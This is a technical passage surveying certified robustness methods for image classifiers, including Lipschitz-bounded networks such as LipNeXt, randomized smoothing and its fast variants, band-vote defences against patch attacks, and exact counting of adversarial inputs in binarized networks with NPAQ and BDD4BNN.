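With a margin of 1.5 and L = 1, the image has a certificate for radius 1.06. If L is 100, the radius is 0.0106. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't help, because it multiplies both the margin and L. For ℓ∞ distance, every score can move by the full L‖δ‖ at once, so the margin is divided by 2L.

When L is unknown, a large margin does not guarantee that adversarial examples are far away. Brau and colleagues show this by comparing two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

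### Why layer constants multiply to useless numbers

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The ReLU has constant 1.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overestimate the network's constant, because different layers can stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has constant 10, so the product is 100, but together they return the input unchanged and have constant 1. With ten such pairs, the product is 10²⁰ while the true constant is still 1. Using that product, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of about 7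 × 10⁻²⁰.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing any length, so they stretch no direction more than another, and a chain of them has constant exactly 1. The product can also be tight for a network with other matrices, such as the two-neuron network from the exact proofs. Its first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which is a reflection followed by a stretch of √2 in every direction. Its output layer also has constant √2, so the product for the margin is 2. The margin at the centre is 3.5, which gives a radius of 3.5 / 2 = 1.75. (The √2 in the formula is not needed because 2 bounds how fast the margin itself changes, not the list of scores.) The margin reaches zero at (1.75, 0), so the certificate is exact.

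The non-linear steps matter too, because a ReLU erases negative values and a deep stack of ReLUs can shrink differences until the bound of 1 is far too high. Networks designed for these certificates often sort small groups of values or take absolute values instead, since neither erases a signal in this way. Attention, the central operation of transformers, is harder to fix because it multiplies functions of the input by each other, so its slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

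There are three main ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training:

- Add a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only for orthogonal W. The weights end up nearly orthogonal, so the constant is only nearly 1.
- Train free numbers θ and compute an orthogonal matrix from them, for example exp(θ − θᵀ). For a 2 × 2 matrix this is a rotation, and θ sets the angle. The extra computation slows training.
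- Start with orthogonal matrices and move only along the set of orthogonal matrices, by multiplying each one by a small rotation at every step.

Training must also produce large margins. Without a suitable loss, a network with L = 1 gives certificates that are valid but have radii close to zero. A typical loss therefore penalizes any image whose margin is below √2 · Lε.

### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used small rotations to train networks with up to two billion weights, while most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million. Computing an exact rotation at every step would be slow, so the program uses only the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + …, which are accurate enough because large networks learn in small steps A. The errors build up, so after each pass through the data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

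LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing. Without the shifts, accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

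The table gives ImageNet results in percent. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two ℓ2 radii, so each radius has its own accuracy on unchanged images. "Generated images" means extra training pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Unchanged (radius 36/255) | Certified at 36/255 | Unchanged (radius 1) | Certified at 1 |
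|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | not given | not given |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | not given | not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8 points higher than LiResNet's, but LipNeXt is about 40 times as large. At 36/255, it leads BRONet by 3.6 points when both train on ImageNet alone, and by half a point when BRONet also trains on generated images. Size does help, since widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes.

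CIFAR-10 allows a closer comparison, because Hu and colleagues trained a small LipNeXt as well:

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Unchanged | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
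| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 to 3.4 points higher than BRONet's when the networks are of similar size and trained on the same data. Adding generated images makes a much larger difference, raising the 256-million-weight network's certified accuracy by 6 to 12 points. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so ever larger gains would need enormous amounts of data.

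These radii are small. The largest, 108/255, is an ℓ2 length of 0.42, whereas a change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The certificates can't be compared directly with the ℓ∞ results from bound propagation.

A Lipschitz certificate is valid only if its value of L is not too small. The power method, a common way to find a matrix's largest singular value, approaches that value from below, so a program that stops early gets too small an L and reports too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one certifier that uncovered exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for a larger share of the images. LipNeXt does much of its arithmetic in a 16-bit format, so whether its Lipschitz constant is really 1 also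 depends on how its software rounds.

### A vote among noisy copies

All of these methods need a network with a special design or special training, and even two billion weights certify only 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1. Randomized smoothing takes any classifier f and builds a new one from it. The new classifier adds random noise to the image many times, runs f on every noisy copy and returns the most frequent label:

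g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest.

The noise η shifts each pixel value by an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Lécuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for such a vote and used it to certify an ImageNet classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares.

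Let p be the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the winning class. If we treat all other classes as a single rival, the smoothed classifier g keeps its label within

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

A normal variable has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5, 1 for p = 0.84 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

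An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the centre of the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof considers the worst f for which the winning class covers a share p of the original cloud. In that case, the winning class lies entirely behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, on the side the cloud moves away from. Any other arrangement leaves the winner at least as many votes after the move. For a share p of the original cloud to lie behind the boundary, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. The winner keeps more than half of the votes until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, so no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result.

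The flat arrangement is itself a possible classifier, so no larger radius could be valid for every f with the same p. Knowing the runner-up's share as well can help when the other votes are divided. The radius is then

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where q is the share of the runner-up. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, this is 0.77σ, compared with 0.25σ from the two-class formula.

Smoothing is also a kind of Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any classifier f. Because the noise limits the sensitivity, the network doesn't have to be designed to limit it.

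### What sampling can and can't establish

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 new ones to count its votes. From the count they calculate a lower limit that is below the true p with probability at least 99.9%, and use it in place of p in the formula. If the network assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 copies to the winning class, the limit is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ.

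This puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the true share might be slightly below 1. At 99.9% confidence the lower limit is

0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

which gives a radius of 3.81σ. A classifier that always returns the same label has an infinite robust radius, but 100,000 votes can't certify it any further than this. More votes help very little: certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes 24 million.

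A larger σ allows larger radii to be certified, but the noise hides more of the image. The table shows the results of Cohen and colleagues on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the best σ for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Unchanged images (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57 | 37 |
| 3 | 1 | 44 | 12 |

They also report 19% at radius 2, with σ = 0.5. That σ must be a misprint, because 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.91.

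An ℓ2 radius of 1 allows one pixel value to change by all 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. But it does not cover changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by one step, because that change has an ℓ2 length of 1.52. Success at this radius is therefore weak evidence of success on the usual ℓ∞ test on ImageNet, where every value can change by four steps.

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable for security-critical uses. Reducing that chance takes only moderately more sampling, although they argue that it would take many more noisy copies. With a one-in-a-billion chance of error, 100,000 unanimous votes still certify a radius of 3.53σ, and three times as many votes restore the original 3.81σ. Sampling at all is the bigger burden, since certifying one photograph took 110 seconds.

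### Whose certificate is it?

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to f. Suppose f labels one exact photograph "ship" and every other image "cat". A noisy copy of the photograph almost never matches it exactly, so all the votes are for "cat" and g has a certificate there. Yet even the slightest change to the photograph changes f's label from "ship" to "cat".

Anyone who wants the protection must therefore use the vote. A prediction needs fewer votes than a certificate. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues got an answer in 0.15 seconds and reached 65% accuracy on ImageNet. The program gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can look for a change within the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie, and the program then often gives no answer, although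 it rarely gives a wrong one.

### Removing the noise first

The formula works for any f, but an ordinary network is a poor choice because it wasn't trained on such noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that with σ = 0.5, smoothing gave a correct certified label for 0.4% of ImageNet images when the network had been trained without noise, and for 56.5% when it had been trained with noise.

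One can clean each noisy copy before classifying it instead of retraining the network. Diffusion models suit this because they generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The denoiser and the classifier together count as f, so the proof needs no changes. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues introduced this method in 2022. *DensePure*, from the same year, denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a vote among the results. Because the parts can be ready-made, the classifier can be very strong. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses one that labels 88.6% of unchanged ImageNet images correctly.

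*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces some of the lost accuracy to the denoiser's errors in estimating the noise, which leave the cleaned images slightly different from real ones. Training the classifier to withstand these errors gave higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The next table compares methods on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 1. The figures for diffusion methods come from *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026), and those for UCAN and LBS come from Lin and colleagues. The times were measured on different machines.

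| Method | Year | Certified accuracy (%) | Time per image | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | 2026 | 22.4 | one run of the network | deterministic |
| Smoothing with noise training | 2019 | 37 | 110 seconds | statistical |
| Diffusion denoising | 2022 | 54.3 | 26 minutes | statistical |
| DensePure | 2022 | 67.0 | 36 minutes | statistical |
| UCAN | 2025 | 50.1 | 2 minutes | statistical |
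| LBS | 2026 | 46.5 | 11 seconds | not established |
| GenEllips | 2026 | 45.7 | 3 minutes | not established |

DensePure still has the highest figure, four years after its release. LipNeXt has much lower accuracy, but it certifies an image in a single run and was trained on ImageNet alone, while the diffusion methods use large pretrained models. UCAN uses noise whose strength varies with direction, which produces an elongated certified region. UCAN's figure is therefore comparable with the others only if "radius" means the shortest distance from the input to the edge of that region.

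### Fast variants that lose the proof

LBS, the method of Lin and colleagues, calculates the effect of noise instead of running the network on noisy copies of the image. It treats most of the network as linear near the image, uses that approximation to calculate how noise would spread the scores, and fits a Dirichlet distribution to the resulting class probabilities. It then draws 100,000 samples from the fitted distribution, which takes much less computation than running the network 100,000 times, and applies the usual confidence limit.

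That limit accounts for the randomness of the samples but not for the difference between the fitted distribution and the real vote. Lin and colleagues prove that part of this difference shrinks as the spread of the scores shrinks, but they don't subtract any error from the radius, so the radius they report is an estimate.

Their own results suggest that the estimate can be badly wrong. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5 and a network trained without noise, counting real votes gave a correct majority for 8.4% of the images and certified none at radius 1. LBS estimated a correct majority for 85.4% and certified 75.2% at that radius. If both methods used the same network, as the comparison implies, about three quarters of all the images had a correct majority according to LBS but not in the real vote.

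GenEllips, the classifier of Emmanouilidis and colleagues, has a similar weakness. It computes a radius by dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant that applies near the image, but it estimates that constant with CLEVER, a sampling method. Sampling can miss the steepest slope, which makes the estimated constant too small and the radius too large.

Another shortcut is to discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* why a label's share of the remaining votes can't go into the usual formula. Suppose the input is a single number, and the program discards noisy copies between −1 and 1, giving label "0" to those below −1 and label "1" to those above 1. For an input of −0.1 and σ = 1, label "0" gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the label changes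 at 0, which is only 0.1 away.

The vote shares must be computed over all copies, including the discarded ones. Of all copies, 18.4% are retained and vote "0", and 13.6% are retained and vote "1". With these shares, the formula for two classes gives a radius of exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also tested an existing image classifier and found confirmed label changes inside the radii computed from shares that left out the discarded copies. The usual formula remains valid when the retained inputs form a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

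Some speed-ups keep the guarantee, such as a method by Voráček that still counts real votes but uses more efficient confidence limits. When Lin and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, it cut the time per image from 124 to 25 seconds, and certified accuracy at radius 1 fell only from 34.6% to 34.2%.

### Counting every vote

Sampling is necessary only because there are too many possible noisy copies to check them all. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids sampling by using a set of altered copies small enough to check completely.

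The attacker can place a square patch of m × m pixels anywhere on the image and fill it with anything, like a sticker on a road sign. The defence shows a network only a vertical band of the image, s pixels wide, and the network votes for a class. The defence repeats this for every position of the band, wrapping around at the edge, and the class with the most votes wins. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 columns, so there are 32 votes.

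A patch can influence a vote only if it overlaps the visible band. A patch m pixels wide overlaps a band s pixels wide in m + s − 1 of the band's positions. For a 5 × 5 patch and bands four pixels wide, that is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 positions. If the patch covers columns 11 to 15, it touches the bands that start at columns 8 to 15. The other 24 copies are identical before and after the attack, so their votes stay the same.

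In the worst case, all eight votes move from the winner to the runner-up. Each move reduces the lead by two, so the winner is safe if its lead exceeds 2 × 8 = 16.

| Votes for cat, dog and ship | Lead | Worst result for cat against dog | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 5, 2 | 20 | 17 to 13 | yes |
| 22, 8, 2 | 14 | 14 to 16 | no |

The first row covers every possible 5 × 5 patch. There are 784 places for the patch inside the image and 256⁷⁵ ways to fill it, or about 3 × 10¹⁸³ combinations, and running the network 32 times is enough to cover them all. The proof holds even if the arithmetic is inexact, as long as the program always gives the same output for the same input.

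Random smoothing can't do this with scattered pixels. An earlier defence by Levine and Feizi kept 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose them. Scattered pixels are also more likely than a block to include part of the patch. In an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, four random pixels do so 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a single 2 × 2 block.

Exact counts also certify more images. With bands on CIFAR-10, counting all the votes certified 57.36% of the validation images, while estimating the shares from random samples certified 50.38%. Sampling certifies fewer because it leaves some uncertainty and because its test requires the winner to keep more than half of the votes. If "cat" has 22 of the 32 votes and no other class has more than 3, the lead of 19 is enough for a certificate when all the votes are counted. But losing eight votes would leave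 "cat" with 14, so the sampled test would fail.

The table compares the method with an earlier certified defence by Chiang and colleagues, which used interval bounds. The figures are certified accuracy, with accuracy on unchanged images in brackets.

| Images and patch size | Interval bounds (%) | Band votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 60.4 (92.0) | 52.4 (96.5) |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 30.3 (47.8) | 57.6 (83.8) |
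| ImageNet, 42 × 42 | not feasible | 13.9 (44.6) |

Later work made the method more practical for large photographs. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) attributes this to vision transformers, which it describes as more accurate in this role and as needing less computation.

The guarantee covers only the stated kind of attack. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) objects that real damage to an image may be irregular or spread over several places. Two separate 5 × 5 patches could touch 16 of the 32 votes. The winning class would then need a lead of more than 32 votes, which is impossible if each band casts one vote. The guarantee also doesn't cover small changes to every pixel, and in tests by Levine and Feizi the band classifier did somewhat worse against them than an undefended network.

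The method counts every vote, but it does not count adversarial examples. A large enough lead proves that there are none. With 22 votes against 8, there could be none or an enormous number, because the rule is based on the worst case, in which one patch turns all eight votes it can affect to "dog", and does not test whether such a patch exists.

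## From 2019: counting the adversarial inputs of binarized networks

A program can count adversarial examples exactly if the region contains finitely many inputs and the network is simple enough to analyse many inputs at once. Binarized networks meet both conditions. Researchers reduce each image to pure black and white, and usually shrink it, so a region is a finite set of on/off patterns. Each neuron's output then depends only on whether at least k of its n inputs have particular values.

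A trained neuron doesn't start out in that form. Its inputs are −1 or +1, and it rescales their weighted sum with decimal constants before it outputs a sign. Baluta, Saxena and colleagues convert a neuron with three inputs of weight 1, which outputs +1 when

0.8 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.63) + 2 ≥ 0.

This holds when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least −0.87. Three values of −1 or +1 can only add up to −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least two of its inputs are +1. If an input had weight −1, the rule would count it when it is −1. A variable or its opposite is called a literal, and every neuron is a rule of the form "at least k of these n literals are true". Comparing the scores of two classes in the last layer is another such rule.

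The perturbation region can also be written as a logical formula. A picture is within two flips of the nine-pixel image if at least seven of the nine pixels keep their original value. The network, the region and the requirement that the label be wrong therefore combine into one formula, whose solutions are the adversarial examples. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues built the first exact formula for a deep network in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and used it to check whether a solution exists. Baluta, Saxena and colleagues count the solutions, a task known as model counting, with a program called NPAQ.

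### A formula with the right number of solutions

Standard solvers accept only lists of short clauses such as "p or q or not r". Expressing "at least 40 of these 100 literals are true" in short clauses requires helper variables. These don't affect the answer to a yes/no question, but they can inflate a count, because a helper that is free to be true or false makes one input appear as two solutions. NPAQ therefore counts distinct inputs and ignores the helpers' values. Its translation guarantees that every adversarial input appears in at least one solution and that no other input appears in any.

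Counting is hard even for binarized networks. Baluta, Saxena and colleagues prove this by turning any list of clauses into a network and a property with exactly as many solutions as the list has. A fast exact counter for these networks would give a fast way to solve every problem in #P, the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP question. The same translation rules out a fast approximate counter that works in all cases, unless NP-complete problems have fast randomized algorithms. So NPAQ relies on a SAT solver, a program that finds a solution to a list of clauses or proves that none exists. SAT solvers can be very slow in the worst case but are often quick in practice.

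### Halving the solutions at random

NPAQ passes its formula to a program called ApproxMC, which *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains. ApproxMC adds random parity constraints to the formula. Each constraint selects a random set of pixels, and a coin flip decides whether the number of those pixels that are on must be even or odd. Any given picture satisfies a constraint with probability ½, and the outcomes for any two pictures are independent. Each constraint therefore removes about half of the solutions.

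The nine-pixel image has 15 adversarial pictures within two flips, each with two of the six lit pixels switched off. Nine of them have one pixel off in each lit column, which leaves an even number on in the left column. The other six have both pixels off in the same column, which leaves an odd number on in the left column. If the constraint selects the left column, it keeps nine pictures when it requires an even number and six when it requires an odd number, and doubling gives an estimate of 18 or 12.

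By chance, a constraint might select only pixels from the dark right column. Those pixels are off in all 15 pictures, so the constraint keeps either all the pictures or none, and the estimate is 30 or 0. To guard against this, ApproxMC repeats the procedure with new constraints and returns the median estimate.

For larger counts it adds constraints until few enough solutions remain for the SAT solver to list. If a formula has a million solutions, about 61 survive 14 constraints, and multiplying the survivors by 2¹⁴ gives the estimate. The user sets a tolerance ε and a permitted chance of failure δ, and the returned count c then satisfies

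Pr[ N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where N is the true count. (This ε has nothing to do with the size of the region.) NPAQ normally uses ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. If a region has 1,000 adversarial examples, the estimate is between 556 and 1,800 with a probability of at least 80%.

The tolerance determines how many solutions may remain before the program starts listing them:

9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)².

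This is about 72 for ε = 0.8 and about 1,300 for ε = 0.1, so greater precision takes much more computation. Reducing δ adds less, since it only requires more repetitions. On one query about a network that predicts income, NPAQ took 16 minutes with ε = 0.8 and 3.1 hours with ε = 0.1. Reducing δ from 0.2 to 0.01 as well raised that to 14.7 hours. All the estimates were within 10% of each other, which suggests that estimates made with loose settings are often more accurate than guaranteed.

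If the whole region has fewer solutions than the threshold, ApproxMC lists them all and returns the exact count, as it would for the 15 pictures above. A count of zero found this way means the region has no adversarial examples, provided the solver works correctly.

### What NPAQ counted

Baluta, Saxena and colleagues trained 84 networks with one to three hidden layers and 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. They built 1,056 formulas from these networks, and NPAQ solved 97.1% of the formulas within 24 hours each. The largest formula had about 3.5 million variables.

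For the robustness tests, they shrank MNIST digits to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels and counted adversarial examples around 30 test images. The table gives average adversarial fractions in percent. "Unfinished" is how many of each network's 120 counts ran out of time.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Accuracy (%) | Up to 2 flips | Exactly 3 | Exactly 4 | Exactly 5 | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
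| 100 | 76 | 11.1 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 22.3 | 0 |
| 50, 20 | 79 | 15.6 | 21.7 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 80 | 10.3 | 14.9 | 16.3 | 24.0 | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88 | 13.2 | 16.0 | 21.2 | 38.7 | 22 |

The most accurate network has the highest average fraction at five flips, but that average covers only 13 of the 30 images because the other 17 counts timed out.

These regions are small enough to check by brute force. A 100-pixel picture has 5,050 neighbours within two flips and about 75 million at exactly five. At a million pictures per second, running the network on all 75 million would take 75 seconds and give the exact count. NPAQ's approach makes more sense for the other questions that Baluta, Saxena and colleagues asked, such as how often a network with a hidden backdoor gives the attacker's chosen label across 2⁹⁶ possible inputs.

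They also used NPAQ to test adversarial training, because earlier work had suggested that plain binarized networks might be more robust than networks trained on attacked images. For each of the four designs, they trained networks with two defences and counted adversarial examples at two stages of training, which gave 16 comparisons with a plain network. The plain network had fewer adversarial examples within two flips in 11 of the 16. At the widest gap, the plain network had 518 adversarial examples on average and the defended one had 961.

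That gap, a factor of 1.86, is the only one of the 16 that exceeds the tolerance of 1.8. Averaging over 30 images probably makes the estimates more accurate than the tolerance requires, but the ranking could still be wrong. An exact brute-force count would have determined the ranking.

### Counting paths in a diagram

A decision diagram gives exact counts without listing the inputs. It reads the pixels one at a time, and each node has two outgoing arrows, one for "on" and one for "off". To decide whether at least five of nine pixels are on, it only needs to track how many pixels have been on so far and how many off. When either number reaches five, the answer is settled. Before that, each number is between 0 and 4, so 5 × 5 = 25 nodes, plus one end point for "yes" and one for "no", are enough to cover all 512 pictures.

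The diagram is small because different pictures share nodes. For example, there are six ways for exactly two of the first four pixels to be on, and all six lead to the same node. From there, the result depends only on the remaining pixels, so the diagram stores the rest only once.

To restrict the diagram to two flips, we also count the pixels that differ from the original and discard any path with a third flip. The table shows how many paths reach each node if the six lit pixels come first in the diagram.

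| Lit pixels read | No flips yet | One flip | Two flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 15 |

Each path reaches a node from the row above, either from the same column if the pixel stays on or from one column to the left if it goes off, so the 15 in the last row is 10 + 5. The three dark pixels come next. On paths with no flips or one flip, at least five pixels are already on, so the answer is "yes" whatever follows. On the 15 paths with two flips, only four pixels are on and no flips remain, so the dark pixels must stay dark and the answer is "no". The region therefore contains exactly 15 adversarial examples.

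The work grows with the number of nodes, not the number of pictures. For a 28 × 28 pixel image, a diagram with 4,674 nodes represents all 2.5 trillion pictures within five flips. A path that reaches an end point with some pixels unread counts once for every way of setting them.

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) describes how to get the robust radius from the same diagram. We give each arrow a weight of 0 if it matches the original pixel and 1 if it doesn't, then look for the path to the other answer with the lowest total weight. For the nine-pixel picture, that total is 2.

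### When diagrams grow too large

Nodes are shared less often when the weights differ. If every weight is 1, a running count of the pixels that are on is enough. If the weights are decimals such as 1.15 and 0.95, different beginnings usually give different running sums, and each sum may need its own node. Shi and colleagues note that with whole-number weights, the number of nodes for a neuron with n inputs is at most proportional to n times the total size of its weights and threshold. For arbitrary weights, the best bound they give is 2 to the power of n/2.

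They tested the effect on a single neuron with 256 inputs that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. The neuron was about 97.8% accurate with weights rounded to one digit and 98.6% with two. Each extra digit made the diagram much larger, and with five digits the program ran out of memory in all ten trials.

Several neurons together are harder to represent. If ten neurons read the same pixels, the diagram has to keep track of ten running counts, and two settings of the first pixels can share a node only if they lead to the same outputs for every setting of the remaining pixels. In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) report that the diagrams for a network with 36 inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons took three hours to build over all possible inputs and used 153 million nodes. For a network with 64 inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons, the program didn't finish in eight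 hours.

Diagrams are much easier to build when they cover only a small region around an image. For the 64-input network, a diagram covering all 83 million pictures within six flips of an image had about 592,000 nodes on average and took three seconds to build.

Shi and colleagues had already compiled whole networks, using a more compact relative of the decision diagram. They trained two convolutional networks to distinguish handwritten 1s from 2s in 16 × 16 pictures, changing only the random seed. These networks had ordinary decimal weights, but their neurons output only 0 or 1.

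| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy (%) | 98.18 | 96.93 |
| Nodes after compiling | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robust radius over all 2²⁵⁶ pictures | 11.77 flips | 3.62 flips |
| Largest robust radius | 27 flips | 13 flips |
| Average robust radius over test images | 4.47 flips | 2.61 flips |

The average covers all pictures, too many to list, and nearly all of them are random static. On real digits, the first network is still more robust, but by a much smaller margin.

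### BDD4BNN

An earlier program by Shih, Darwiche and Choi treated the network largely as a black box and learned the diagram by querying the network. Zhang and colleagues report that this took 403 seconds for the inputs within six flips on a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons. Their own program, BDD4BNN, builds the diagrams directly from the neurons' rules, which takes about three seconds for the larger 64-input network above.

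BDD4BNN starts with a diagram of the region. It builds the diagrams for the first layer's neurons within that region and works out which patterns of on and off neurons can occur. It then builds the next layer for those patterns only, joins the two diagrams, and continues to the output. This produces one diagram per class, and each picture in the region belongs to exactly one of them. The number of adversarial examples is the size of the region minus the number of pictures in the correct class. The other diagrams show which wrong labels occur and how often.

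The largest networks had 784 inputs and up to 200 hidden neurons. Zhang and colleagues ran BDD4BNN and NPAQ on regions around ten test images, one for each digit. The table shows some of the averages.

| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Flips | NPAQ estimate | NPAQ seconds | BDD4BNN count | BDD4BNN seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | up to 2 | 875 | 271 | 1,806 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 100 | up to 4 | 1,023,798 | 3,862 | 1,501,691 | 662 |
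| 100 | 50, 20 | up to 2 | 1,601 | 188 | 2,261 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 50, 20 | up to 4 | 1,636,070 | 1,862 | 1,829,103 | 45 |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | up to 2 | 12,083 | 3,831 | 28,736 | 5.5 |

BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times as fast as NPAQ, and its counts are exact. On the 100-input networks, its speed advantage shrinks as the region grows because its running time rises faster than NPAQ's. On the 784-input network, the advantage grows from 693 times at two flips to 1,250 times at four, where BDD4BNN still takes only about six seconds.

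Many of the pictures in these counts aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the network had already misclassified the original image. The network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons got six of the ten originals wrong. For the 784-input network, the average of 28,736 pictures per image comes entirely from two of the ten images: a 5 that it mislabels before any change, and a 1 that a single flip can make it mislabel.

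NPAQ finished 115 estimates, and 89 of them (77%) were within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is less than the promised 80%, but the shortfall is only three estimates, which could easily be chance.

One of the published counts must be wrong. For a network with layers of 100 and 50 neurons, Zhang and colleagues report that on average 97% of the pictures within four flips are misclassified, compared with 26% within three. But another of their tables gives at most 3% within four flips for four of the same ten images, so the average can't be above 68%.

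### The largest safe distance

BDD4BNN can also enlarge or shrink a region step by step to find the greatest number of flips at which the adversarial fraction stays within a chosen limit. It reuses the diagrams it has already built, so each step only adds or removes the outermost pictures. If the limit is zero, the result is a certificate that no picture within that many flips is adversarial.

For the 784-input network with 180 hidden neurons, eight of the ten images had no adversarial examples within six flips, the largest distance reported. About 3 × 10¹⁴ images lie within six flips of each image, and checking them at a million per second would take ten years. BDD4BNN took about 30 seconds for the easiest of the eight and three hours for the hardest.

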